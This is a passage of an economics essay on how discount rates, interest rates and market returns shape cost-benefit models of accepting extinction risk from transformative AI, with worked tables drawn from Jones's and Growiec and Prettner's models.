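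Growiec and Prettner list "the fear of individual death or human extinction" among the motives for ρ. Their model also multiplies welfare at each date by the probability that humanity has survived until then. That probability covers only the risk from AI, since they leave other extinction risks out. They therefore count the same risk twice if the fear of extinction in ρ includes extinction by AI, but not if it is limited to other causes, such as nuclear war.

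They also suggest that if society gives extinction more weight than its true probability warrants, the excess adds to ρ. This avoids double counting, but oddly, it can make a society that fears extinction more also more willing to accept it. In their results for γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, raising ρ from 1% to 3% slightly raises the tolerable probability of immediate extinction and brings the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction forward by about 400 years.

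### Splitting the allowance

Splitting the extinction allowance into an AI part and a non-AI part fixes the double counting. The AI part enters the model as an explicit risk, and only the non-AI part stays in ρ.

The British Treasury already separates risk from impatience to some extent. According to Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), the Treasury's standard discount rate of 3.5% comes from a Ramsey rule with an extra term, L, alongside pure time preference. Oxera's *Social time preference rate for use in long term discounting* (2018) calls L "changing life chances". The next step would be to split L by cause.

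Nobody knows the right split, but published estimates can illustrate one. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, or 16.7%. Growiec and Prettner report that about 10 of those 16.7 percentage points come from AI. The 3% risk from AI that they cite from Metaculus is also part of a larger total, 5%.

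Both breakdowns give AI a share of about 60%. Removing that share would cut Stern's 0.1% allowance in ρ to 0.04%. But the agreement is weaker than it looks, because Ord's total is more than three times the forecasters' and includes catastrophes that permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone. Stern also chose his allowance in 2006 with dangers such as meteorites and nuclear war in mind, and if he gave AI no weight, the allowance contains no AI risk to remove.

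Some dangers also resist sorting by cause. A pandemic that someone engineers with an AI's help could go in either part.

### The size of the error

The next table shows how removing part of ρ changes the risk cutoff in Jones's working-paper model. These new calculations use the same assumptions as the earlier swap of Stern's and Nordhaus's parameters.

| ρ used in the model | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 1 |
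|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 4.3% | 42% |
| 1.0% (Nordhaus, less half a point) | 3.5% | 50% |
| 0.1% (Stern's full allowance) | 0.5% | 75% |
| 0.04% (Stern, less a 60% AI share) | 0.2% | 78% |
| Approaching zero (all of Stern's allowance removed) | approaches zero | approaches 80% |

Counting extinction risk twice makes the planner too willing to deploy the AI at γ = 2 and too cautious under log utility, because the direction of ρ's effect depends on γ.

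The correction to Nordhaus's ρ is modest. Half a percentage point is also a high guess at the overlap, because few savers can have had in mind a hazard of 0.5% a year, which implies a 39% chance of extinction within a century.

The correction matters more if AI creates a lasting hazard. With γ = 2 and ρ = 1.5%, the planner would accept an AI that added as much as 0.067% a year to the extinction hazard. Lowering ρ to 1% cuts that limit by almost half, to 0.036%. The same change cuts the acceptable one-time risk by about a fifth.

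Ordinary mortality could be a larger source of error than extinction. If savers discount by 1% a year because they expect to die, a planner who counts later generations should not include that 1%, since births replace the people who die. Removing it lowers Nordhaus's ρ from 1.5% to 0.5%, which lowers the cutoff at γ = 2 to 2.2%.

With Stern's ρ, removing the whole allowance makes total welfare infinite with or without the AI, so the cutoffs in the last row are only limits. Chichilnisky and colleagues show that their equal treatment of generations makes sense only if the chance of survival falls fast enough to keep the expected number of people finite. A hazard of 0.1% a year gives humanity another 1,000 years on average, and 0.04% gives it 2,500. Stern's allowance therefore represents extinction risk and also keeps total welfare finite. If a modeller moves all of it into the AI hazard, the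 future without AI is not discounted at all.

Their argument for maximising expected total welfare also requires utility to have an upper and a lower bound, but the log utility that Stern used has neither.

Even after a partial correction, the cutoff at γ = 2 depends on a guess about the size of ρ. When ρ is very small, faster growth adds about 40 units of utility over the whole future, while the future is worth about 7/ρ units. The cutoff is therefore about 40ρ/7, or 5.7ρ. If ρ includes only hazards unrelated to AI, the planner accepts a one-time risk from AI about equal to the risk humanity faces from those other hazards over six years, so halving the estimate of those hazards halves the acceptable risk from AI.

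This assumes that AI leaves the other hazards unchanged. If a successful AI cut them from 0.04% to 0.02% a year, for example by making pandemics easier to stop, the future would be worth about twice as much, and the cutoff would rise from 0.2% to about 50%. Using the same ρ with and without the AI excludes this benefit by assumption.

### The paradox of doom

Putting extinction risk into the discount rate also seems to weaken the case for preventing extinction. *The Paradox of Doom*, by Growiec and Prettner, argues this using a model in which death is the only reason to discount. Each year humanity faces an extinction hazard h, and each person separately faces a mortality rate m that is the same at every age.

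Let m be the annual risk of dying from ordinary causes and h the annual risk of extinction. A selfish person discounts at about m + h, because they do not care which of the two kills them. If m is 1% and h is 0.1%, the rate is 1.1% a year. Someone who values their descendants' welfare as much as their own discounts less, because children replace the people who die. In a population of constant size, births offset m completely, but the person still discounts at h, or 0.1%, because extinction kills the descendants too.

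Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" perspective, which gives an intermediate result. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so one birth only partly offsets one death, and some discounting for mortality remains.

Suppose people learn that h is really 1%. The selfish person's discount rate rises from 1.1% to about 2%, while the altruist's rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The altruist used to value a benefit fifty years away at about 95% of the same benefit today, and now values it at about 61%. Projects that cost money now and bring benefits much later become less attractive, and Growiec and Prettner argue that these include projects to prevent extinction. Less prevention raises the hazard further, which raises discount rates again.

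The effect depends on people's beliefs about the hazard. People who ignore the risk stay patient but see nothing to prevent, while people who recognise it become impatient. Growiec and Prettner think this helps explain why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes from climate change, pandemics and AI.

The argument depends on the date of extinction being uncertain. If everyone knew the date, they would discount the years before it only for their own mortality, however near it was.

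### When people can reduce the hazard

Growiec and Prettner derive discount rates for a fixed hazard and then infer how those rates would affect prevention, but their model contains no decision about safety spending. Unlike other long-term investments, prevention changes the hazard that raised the discount rate.

A simple calculation shows when the paradox remains after this change. Suppose that ρ is 1%, excluding any extinction risk, and that welfare stays constant for as long as humanity survives. The future is then worth 1/(ρ + h) years of present welfare. The table shows how much three safety measures would add to that value.

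| Yearly hazard | Value of the future | Gain from cutting the hazard by 0.1 points | Gain from halving it | Gain from ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 years | 9 years | 4 years | 9 years |
| 1% | 50 years | 3 years | 17 years | 50 years |

The paradox holds for a measure that removes a fixed 0.1 points. Such a measure is worth less in the more dangerous world, where people have a good chance of dying from the danger that remains. Halving or ending the hazard is worth more there. (The gain from halving it starts to fall again once the hazard is above about 1.4%.)

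The paradox does not arise for a one-time risk like the one in Jones's model. Removing a probability δ of immediate extinction saves δ times the value of the future. If δ is 10% instead of 1%, the benefit of removing it is ten times as large, and the discount rate for later years does not change.

Growiec and Prettner themselves allow for an exception. If people believed that a measure would lower the extinction risk, they would approve it and become more patient. This exception is broad, since anyone who proposes an AI safety measure presumably believes that it will lower the risk. The paradox applies more clearly to ordinary long-term investments, such as railways, whose benefits depend on humanity's survival but which don't make survival more likely.

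Climate economists had already studied hazards that policy can change. Tsur and Zemel (2008), in *Endogenous discounting and climate policy*, add the yearly chance of an abrupt climate catastrophe to the discount rate. This raises the rate, as in the paradox, but also makes it depend on emissions. That dependence strongly affects the best policy, which is to stop emitting greenhouse gases at a finite date so that the danger disappears in the long run.

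Tsur and Zemel also find that companies in unregulated markets ignore the dependence, because the risk is a public bad, a harm that falls on everyone. A company that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but barely changes the hazard, so it treats the hazard as fixed. The paradox of doom is therefore more convincing as a description of people and companies acting separately than as advice to a planner, who can change the hazard for everyone. Growiec and Prettner's proposals, which include international coordination on AI safety, would give governments some of that power.

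An economic model of AI catastrophe should therefore treat a preventable hazard as something the planner chooses, with its own costs and benefits, and include in ρ only the dangers that the decision cannot affect.

Descriptive calibration faces another difficulty when policy can change the hazard. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *On the Value of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compare the standard sum of discounted welfare with a "multiplicative" version, in which the planner is also averse to risk in total welfare. Both can reproduce the same economy at the same interest rate when there is no pollution problem. When pollution raises the risk of collapse, much stricter policy is optimal under the multiplicative version. Matching an interest rate therefore does not determine how strongly a planner should respond to a preventable catastrophe, even if ρ includes no extinction risk.

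## Do interest rates already contain expectations about AI?

Interest rates depend on what savers expect as well as on how impatient they are. If savers already expect a boom or a catastrophe from AI, an economist who infers ρ from today's rates may mistake those expectations for impatience. The mistake then carries over into the model used to judge whether the boom is worth the risk.

### What a saver wants in return for waiting

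With a yearly extinction hazard h, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + h + γg

Here g is the growth savers expect over the life of the loan, which may differ from past growth. Suppose a saver with γ = 2 is deciding whether to lend $1,000 for a year.

- Her ρ is 0.5%, so she wants about $5 simply for waiting.
- She thinks there is a 0.4% chance of human extinction before the borrower repays her. The money would then be useless, so she wants another $4.
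- She expects to be 2.3% richer next year. An extra dollar will then be worth about 4.6% less to her than a dollar today, so she wants another $46.

Altogether she wants $55, or 5.5% interest. If other savers have the same preferences and expectations, the market rate will be 5.5% too.

People have less reason to save if they expect to be richer or to die soon, so either expectation raises interest rates. We can't tell from the rate alone whether savers expect wealth, expect death or are just impatient.

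### How expectations become impatience

Suppose an economist observes the 5.5% rate and assumes that savers expect growth to stay at its past rate of 2%. With γ = 2, growth accounts for 4 points of the rate, and the economist attributes the other 1.5 points to ρ. That matches Nordhaus's value but is three times these savers' true ρ. Of the extra point, 0.4 comes from fear and 0.6 from the extra growth they expect.

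In Jones's working-paper model, this mistake raises the cutoff, the highest extinction risk worth accepting, from 2.2% to 4.3%. The reasoning is circular because the economist evaluates AI using a discount rate that already reflects savers' expectations about AI. As with double counting, the more savers fear extinction, the higher the cutoff is at γ = 2.

Under log utility the error has the opposite sign. The same expectations and the same 5.5% rate imply a true ρ of 2.8%, but the economist would infer 3.5%. The cutoff would then be 26% when it should be 30%.

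Inferring ρ from interest rates and past growth can lead economists to count extinction risk twice, and it also puts expected growth into ρ. Using surveys of growth forecasts instead of past growth would remove some of the error, but forecasters may not expect what investors expect, and the economist would still need to know how much extinction risk savers have in mind. Economists who set ρ prescriptively avoid this problem because they don't infer it from interest rates.

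### What low interest rates suggest about AI

In a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use the same equation to infer investors' expectations from interest rates. With log utility and ρ = 1%, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. Real rates in their data had never exceeded 5%. The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%.

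Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) concluded from low long-term real interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. If investors were wrong, others could profit by betting that real rates would rise.

This inference requires real rates to rise when people expect faster growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested this link in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, using professional forecasts of growth and inflation over the next ten years in 89 countries. They compared the growth forecasts with yields on inflation-linked bonds or, for a larger sample, with ordinary bond yields minus forecast inflation. They also subtracted an estimate of default risk. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by 0.53 points on average, with estimates ranging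 from about 0.2 to 1.

The relationship is consistent but weak. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The relationship is also a correlation. The 2023 paper listed a test of causation based on news about patents as still in progress.

The 0.53 estimate is a problem for the AI models. In the simplest version of the theory, it is an estimate of γ. If γ is that low and growth is 10%, the future with AI has infinite value unless the effective discount rate exceeds 4.7%. Chow and colleagues put little weight on the exact number, and noise in the forecasts would bias it towards zero. Still, an economist who cites this evidence for the effect of growth on interest rates and then assumes γ = 2 needs to explain the difference.

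Chow and colleagues revised their work in June 2026. According to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026), the new version still concludes that expected growth and extinction risk both raise real rates, and that uncertainty about future consumption can lower them.

Low rates are good evidence against a confident expectation of transformative AI, but poor evidence against a modest one. An extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to people after 30 years of very fast growth, and nothing after extinction. A combined 10% chance of these outcomes therefore makes a 30-year bond worth about 10% less today, which raises its annual yield by only 0.35 percentage points. A probability p raises the yield by −ln(1 − p)/30, so even a 50% chance adds only 2.3 points.

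### Objections to reading expectations from rates

Critics of this argument doubt that the few investors who expect transformative AI could move the market. They argue that winnings would be worthless after extinction and worth little in a time of plenty. These investors could spend more now, but interest rates would hardly change unless tens of millions of people did the same. Chow and colleagues answer that investors can bet on higher real rates directly, and they put the potential gains in the US Treasury market at $1 trillion or more. They add that their argument holds even if households are completely short-sighted, as long as traders in financial markets look ahead. But a trader can enjoy the winnings only if other investors notice AI well before it arrives, and the two sides disagree about whether they will.

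Extinction is a harder case because nobody can insure against it, so fear of it can raise rates only by making people save less. Chow and colleagues support this mechanism with studies of individual mortality. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that such individual responses need not change an economy's interest rate. People may also take a diagnosis more seriously than a forecast about AI. If fear of AI does not change how much people save, it does not raise the inferred ρ.

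Fear of stagnation can offset the effect of expected growth. With γ = 2 and normal growth of 2%, a dollar received in 30 years is worth 3.3 times as much if consumption has not grown as it is if consumption has grown normally. A 4% chance of 30 years without growth is therefore enough to cancel the effect of a 10% chance of a boom or extinction. The interest rate would be the same as if investors had not considered AI, and the economist would infer the right ρ by coincidence.

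Similarly, people who expect AI to enrich others but not themselves may save more. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy investors influence asset prices the most, so their expectations matter most. They also argue that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit most of the economy.

Nicholas Decker raises a different problem in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). If AI makes goods much better, a dollar may buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now, so people would want to save more. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep extra consumption valuable. In that case, an AI boom would leave interest rates unchanged, but extinction risk would still raise them.

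### Bond yields around AI model releases

Andrews and Farboodi test whether news about AI affects bond yields. The 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They measure changes in US government bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, and repeat this with 30 days on each side. They compare these changes with the changes around randomly chosen dates in the same years.

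Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time with the shorter window and 13% with the longer one. Yields also fell in Andrews and Farboodi's 2025 version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024.

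They divided the releases into good and bad news using Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive. The predicted date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group and did not change significantly around the second.

This is the reverse of what the simple equation predicts if faster AI progress means faster growth or more danger. Taken literally, with γ = 2, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because growth is multiplied by γ. Over 30 releases, the growth effect would add up to almost 1.5 points, which would eliminate most of normal growth. Andrews and Farboodi call these effects surprisingly large and consider other explanations:

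- AI may shift wealth towards people who own risky assets, leaving the people who buy safe bonds with less to consume.
- Gains from AI may go to wealthy households that save much of what they receive, and their demand for safe assets would lower yields.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose. The cost of insuring against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

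*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extends the study to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Andrews and Farboodi, yields rose around open-weight releases and fell around closed ones. This difference makes it harder to treat all model releases as the same kind of news.

The studies give some evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but they do not show how much of the level of interest rates is due to expectations about AI. If good news about AI does lower rates, an economist who infers ρ from those rates would get a value that is too low. A fall of 0.1 percentage points would cause only a small error, since raising ρ from 1.5% to 1.6% at γ = 2 raises the cutoff only from 4.3% to 4.5%.

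### Real interest rates in 2026

Yields fell around model releases, but long-term real rates rose over the whole period. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75%, which he called the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. In July, Axios' *The bond market's new bet on interest rates* (2026) reported that bond prices implied higher real rates even as investors expected less inflation.

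Halperin attributes the rise in interest rates since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, though he thinks borrowing to build data centers is probably pushing rates up too. The asset manager State Street emphasizes persistent government deficits and the growing supply of Treasury bonds. A Reuters columnist gives AI a larger role, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years and expectations of faster productivity growth. The bond manager PIMCO argues that AI may lower real rates in the medium term, because worried households would save more and investors would expect government finances to improve.

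Halperin still thinks current interest rates show that investors do not expect growth of 10% or 30% soon. But he says expectations of 5% growth would be hard to detect from rates.

### Competition for wealth before AI arrives

AI could also change interest rates without any change in ρ or h. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI takes over work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth when AI arrives, so households compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. They accept a lower productive return on capital because owning it also increases their share. If shares are proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

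An economist who assumed log utility and 2% growth would infer a ρ of 1% from the 3% rate and a ρ of 8% to 14% from the higher rates. In Jones's model, the cutoff would fall from 50% to between 9% and 14%, even though nobody had become less patient.

Maresca's later model gives the opposite result. In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. Someone who inferred ρ from a risk-free rate of zero, assuming log utility and using past growth of 2%, would get −2%. Theory alone is therefore not enough to tell whether expectations about AI make the inferred ρ too high or too low.

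### How large is the error now?

The next table shows the error if expectations about AI raise rates as the simple equation predicts. In every row, the economist observes a 30-year rate of 5.5% and assumes 2% growth. The ρ they infer is too high unless the probability in the first column is zero. They would report a cutoff of 4.3% at γ = 2 or 26% under log utility. The last two columns show the cutoffs with the true ρ.

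| Investors' probability of an AI boom or extinction within 30 years | Effect on the 30-year rate | Correct cutoff, γ = 2 | Correct cutoff, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 4.3% | 26% |
| 10% | +0.35 points | 3.8% | 28% |
| 20% | +0.74 points | 2.9% | 30% |
| 30% | +1.19 points | 1.5% | 34% |

If investors ignore AI, the economist makes no error. If they give it a 10% chance of transforming or ending the world within 30 years, the error is much smaller than the effect of switching between the two values of γ. At γ = 2, the error becomes serious as that probability approaches 36%. At 36%, expectations about AI would account for the whole 1.5% that the economist attributes to impatience, and the correct cutoff would be close to zero.

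The American 30-year real rate rose by about 1.15 points between the end of 2022 and March 2026. If AI caused the whole increase, investors would be giving a boom or extinction a probability of about 29%. That is probably too high, because analysts attribute much of the rise to deficits and monetary policy. If AI caused a third of it, the probability would be about 11% and the correct cutoff at γ = 2 would be about 3.7%. If fears of stagnation held the rate down, the probability could be higher, but the error in ρ would be smaller, because it depends only on AI's net effect on the rate.

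### Using interest rates from before AI

Economists could try to avoid circular reasoning by using interest rates from before investors took AI seriously, for example before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They would have to assume that people's patience has not changed since then and that the older rates reflect it accurately.

The second assumption is doubtful, because rates also moved a great deal for reasons unrelated to AI. The American 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and reached 1.6% by the end of that year. With log utility and 2% growth, the March figure implies a ρ below −2% and the December figure a ρ of −0.4%. The rate in March 2026 implies 0.75%. The choice of month within 2022 therefore changes ρ by more than everything that has happened since. (The negative values arise because safe government bonds pay so little, and an economist who matched the return on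 shares would infer a much higher ρ.)

Averaging rates over several decades would smooth out these swings but introduce other distortions. Chow and colleagues note that population growth has slowed, people spend longer in retirement, populations have aged and capital markets may have become more integrated. Any of these changes could have moved interest rates without changing how patient people are. Older rates may also reflect fears of dangers unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war, but those can stay in ρ.

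## Which market return should a model match?

Nordhaus and the US Environmental Protection Agency both used descriptive calibration, but Nordhaus matched a 5.5% return on capital and the agency matched a 2% government bond yield. *Tail Hedge Discounting and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013) points out that someone who accepts the descriptive approach still has to decide "which real-world interest rate to use", and calls the gap between safe and average returns enormous.

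Since 1900, American shares have returned 6.6% a year after inflation, bonds 1.6% and short-term Treasury bills 0.5%, according to figures from Marsh, Staunton and Dimson's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook* (2026), as reported by Investment Officer. At those rates, $100 would grow over a century to about $60,000 in shares, $490 in bonds and $165 in bills.

Safe returns are now above their long-run average. FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* gives a real yield of 2.78% on inflation-linked bonds in October 2026, up from 2.18% in June. Shares have no comparable figure because nobody promises a return on them, so economists use past averages, or current prices and profit forecasts, to estimate the return investors expect.

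### Systematic risk

Shares have to pay more than bonds because they tend to lose value when people are already short of money. Suppose that in 30 years people are equally likely to be three times as rich as today or no richer. With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth a ninth as much to them if they are three times as rich. The table compares three investments, each with an expected payoff of $50, for someone with ρ = 1%.

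| Payoff in 30 years | Value today | Discount rate on the expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $100 if people are richer, otherwise nothing | $4 | 8.3% |
| $50 in either case | $21 | 3.0% |
| $100 if people are no richer, otherwise nothing | $37 | 1.0% |

The same person, with the same ρ and γ, uses all three discount rates, because an investment that pays when everyone is rich should be discounted at a higher rate than one that pays in bad times.

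Economists call risk that moves with the whole economy systematic risk. Investors can reduce other risks by holding many different assets, so only systematic risk earns a higher return. Its usual measure is beta (β), the percentage by which an investment's payoff rises when total consumption is 1% higher. The discount rate is then

r = safe rate + β × risk premium

where the risk premium is the extra return on an investment with a beta of 1. Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018), in *The climate beta*, put the American safe rate at about 1.6% and the premium at about 4.8 percentage points over the past 150 years. On those figures, a project with a beta of 1 has a discount rate of 6.4%. If its beta is −0.5, because it pays most in bad times, the rate is −0.8%.

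### The beta of climate policy

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman used this reasoning against both sides of the climate dispute in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007). He put the safe rate at about 1% and the return on shares at about 7%. Stern's climate model, like most others, treats damage as a percentage of output, so avoiding damage is worth more when the economy is larger. This gives climate policy a beta of 1 and a discount rate of about 7%. At that rate, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth less than $1 today, and Stern's case for rapid emissions cuts no longer holds.

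But Weitzman also thought modellers had made damage proportional to output mostly for convenience. Climate change does the most harm to farming, coasts and the natural world, which may have little connection with progress in computers or medicines. He calculated that if only half of the benefit from cutting emissions moves with the economy, the discount rate over a century is 1.7%. That is close to Stern's 1.4%, although it comes from market returns. He used the value of one half, without defending it, to show how much the discount rate depends on an assumption that Nordhaus and other modellers had hardly examined.

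His 1.7% also depends on how he combined the two rates. The usual beta formula would give 1% + 0.5 × 6% = 4%. Weitzman instead discounted half the benefit at 7% and half at 1%. After a century, the half discounted at 7% is worth almost nothing, so nearly all of the value comes from the half discounted at 1%. The $1,000 of damage is worth about $184 under his method and $18 under the usual one. In *Rare Disasters, Tail-Hedged Investments, and Risk-Adjusted Discount Rates* (2012), Weitzman later derived a rate that starts at the usual formula's value and falls towards the safe rate over time.

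Dietz and colleagues estimated the beta of emissions cuts by running DICE 50,000 times with ten uncertain inputs. Two effects work in opposite directions:

- If technology improves faster than expected, people are richer, but they also emit more. Emissions cuts are then more valuable in rich futures, which makes beta positive.
- If the climate is more sensitive than expected, warming makes people poorer and emissions cuts more valuable, which makes beta negative.

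The first effect was stronger. Beta was close to 1 for about a century and then fell to about 0.5 if governments did little to cut emissions.

However, a high beta does not necessarily weaken the case for acting. It raises the discount rate, but it also means that the benefits grow with the economy. With 2% growth and γ = 2, Dietz and colleagues find that the growth in benefits outweighs the higher rate. A modeller who applies the return on shares to a fixed benefit would include the higher rate but leave out the growth in benefits.

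### Which kind of investment is AI safety?

The beta of AI safety spending depends on what the spending prevents. Some spending protects the gains from successful AI, for example by stopping system failures that would reduce consumption by 1% during a boom. The payoff comes when people are rich, so beta is positive. After 30 years of 10% growth, consumption is 20 times today's level. Before any allowance for ρ, preventing a 1% loss at that point is worth as much as 1% of today's consumption under log utility, but 0.05% of today's consumption with γ = 2.

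Other spending protects against partial catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or an attack on power grids that leaves the survivors poor. With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much as today if consumption falls to half of today's level. If ρ = 1%, a dollar that arrives in such a catastrophe 30 years from now has a discount rate of −3.6% a year. The return on bonds would be too high for this spending, and the return on shares would be far too high.

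Preventing extinction fits neither description. Its main benefit is that people exist to consume anything at all, and beta only captures differences in how much money is worth to people who are alive.

Asset prices cannot supply the missing value, because no investment can pay its owner after extinction. A saver would pay nothing for a promise of money in that event, whether she thought extinction was a tragedy or didn't care about it. Savers who expect a yearly risk of extinction do add that risk to the returns they require, but they add the same amount for bonds and shares, so the gap between the two returns gives no information about extinction.

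Discounting future lives at a market rate also requires raising their monetary value as consumption grows. A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today. With γ = 2 and consumption ten times today's level, it is worth 69 years of consumption at that higher level, or 690 at today's. An extra unit of consumption then adds only a hundredth as much utility as it does now, so a year of life is worth 690/100 = 6.9 units of utility, against 6 today. The rise in what people would pay to stay alive cancels the part of the interest rate that comes from growth, leaving ρ. Discounting future lives at 7% while valuing each at today's $10 million omits that rise.

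One programme can have all of these benefits. Better security at an AI laboratory might prevent costly breakdowns, stop criminals from using a model to cause a disaster and lower the risk of extinction. A single discount rate would misstate the value of at least one of these benefits.

### Bonds and shares in Jones's model

Market returns can still affect decisions about extinction indirectly, because modellers use them to choose ρ and γ. The next table shows how much the choice of return matters in Jones's richer model. These new calculations use the same assumptions as the swap of Stern's and Nordhaus's parameters. Pure time preference is fixed at 1%, and γ is set so that the simple Ramsey rule gives the return in the first column.

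| Real return to match | γ | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (safe bonds) | 0.75 | any risk short of certainty |
| 3% | 1 | 50% |
| 4% | 1.5 | 8.7% |
| 5% | 2 | 3.5% |
| 7% (shares) | 3 | 1.2% |

Matching the safe rate requires 2.5% = 1% + γ × 2%, so γ is 0.75. Only the future with the AI then has infinite value, because ρ is 1%, which is below (1 − γ) × 10% = 2.5% but above (1 − γ) × 2% = 0.5%. The same is true in most of Growiec and Prettner's cases with γ = 0.7.

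For shares, γ is 3 and the ceiling on utility is 6.5.

- Without the AI, the discounted sum is 6.5/0.01 − 0.5/(0.01 + 2 × 0.02) = 640.
- With the AI, it is 6.5/0.01 − 0.5/(0.01 + 2 × 0.10) = 647.6.
- The cutoff is 1 − 640/647.6, or about 1.2%.

The value with the AI becomes infinite when the model is matched to a return of 2.8% or less. The yield on ten-year inflation-linked bonds was just below that level in October 2026. If the yield rose to 3% and nothing about AI changed, the model would imply rejecting any extinction risk above 50%.

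The effect also depends on which parameter is adjusted to match the return. With log utility and a variable ρ, matching the 2.5% bond rate gives ρ = 0.5% and a cutoff of 62%, while matching the 7% return on shares gives ρ = 5% and a cutoff of 20%. The difference between these cutoffs is still large, but much smaller than the one in the table. An economist who fixed γ at 2 would need a ρ of −1.5% to match the bond rate, which makes the value of the future infinite with or without the AI.

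### Disasters and the gap between the two returns

A better model might explain both returns with one plausible pair of parameters, but it would need more than ordinary fluctuations in growth. Weitzman considered an economy with ρ = 2%, γ = 2 and average growth of 2%, where growth in a typical year differs from the average by about 2 percentage points. Standard theory then predicts a safe rate of 5.9% and a return on shares of 6.0%. When he solved for the values that would produce the observed returns of 1% and 7%, he got ρ = 151% and γ = 150. Someone with γ = 150 would give up 0.57% of her consumption to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower it by 1%.

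In 1988, the economist Thomas Rietz proposed that investors were worried about a small chance of economic collapse. Shares would lose value just when people were desperate for money, so this risk makes them unattractive and makes safe bonds attractive as insurance. Robert Barro supported this explanation in 2006 with evidence from the twentieth century, including both world wars and the Great Depression. He estimated that a country had a 1.7% chance each year of entering a disaster that reduced output per person by at least 15%. The largest fall was 64%.

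A small disaster risk can explain both returns in the Jones example. Suppose an investor has ρ = 3.5% and γ = 4, expects 2% growth in normal times, and fears a 0.6% chance each year that consumption will halve.

1. Impatience and normal growth would make her require 3.5% + 4 × 2% = 11.5%.
2. After a halving of consumption, a dollar would be worth 2⁴ = 16 times as much to her. The insurance from a bond that still pays is worth 0.6% × (16 − 1) = 9 points a year, so she accepts 2.5%.
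3. Shares lose half their value in the disaster and give her only half as much protection, so she requires 7%.

An economist who ignored disasters and set ρ at 1% would wrongly infer γ = 0.75 from the investor's bonds and γ = 3 from her shares. In the Jones model, the investor's actual preferences give a cutoff of 1.4%. The cutoff rises to 2.9% if the same disasters can also happen after deployment, because faster growth then protects people from poverty.

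Even with disasters included, two market returns cannot determine all three of ρ, γ and the probability of disaster. An investor with ρ = 5.5% and γ = 3 who believes the same disaster has a 1.3% chance of happening each year would accept exactly the same returns. Past data are also a weak guide to the probability of disaster. Weitzman argued that people can never observe enough rare disasters to know how likely they are, and that this uncertainty could itself explain the gap.

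If investors feared an AI catastrophe that would leave survivors, they would want more insurance, so the safe rate would fall relative to the return on shares.

### AI shares as insurance

Returns also differ among stocks, and *Hedging the Singularity* shows how this could happen without any difference in preferences. Chen's model has a household that represents ordinary investors and a group of AI owners who hold private stakes in AI companies. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden advance in AI. If one occurs, total consumption rises by 50% but the household's share of it halves, so the household's consumption falls by 25% (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75).

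Publicly traded AI shares offer some protection. They pay 15% of all dividends before the singularity and 32% after it, and their dividends more than triple. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. In years without a singularity, these prices imply a return of about 5.8% on AI shares and 9.7% on the others. Both returns are consistent with a single household whose ρ is about 4% and γ is 4.

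The household would rather insure itself fully by buying some of the AI owners' private stakes, but it can't, because founders do not sell all their shares and some of the companies that will profit from AI do not exist yet. Economists call such markets incomplete. If the household could trade these stakes, most of the extra value of AI shares would disappear.

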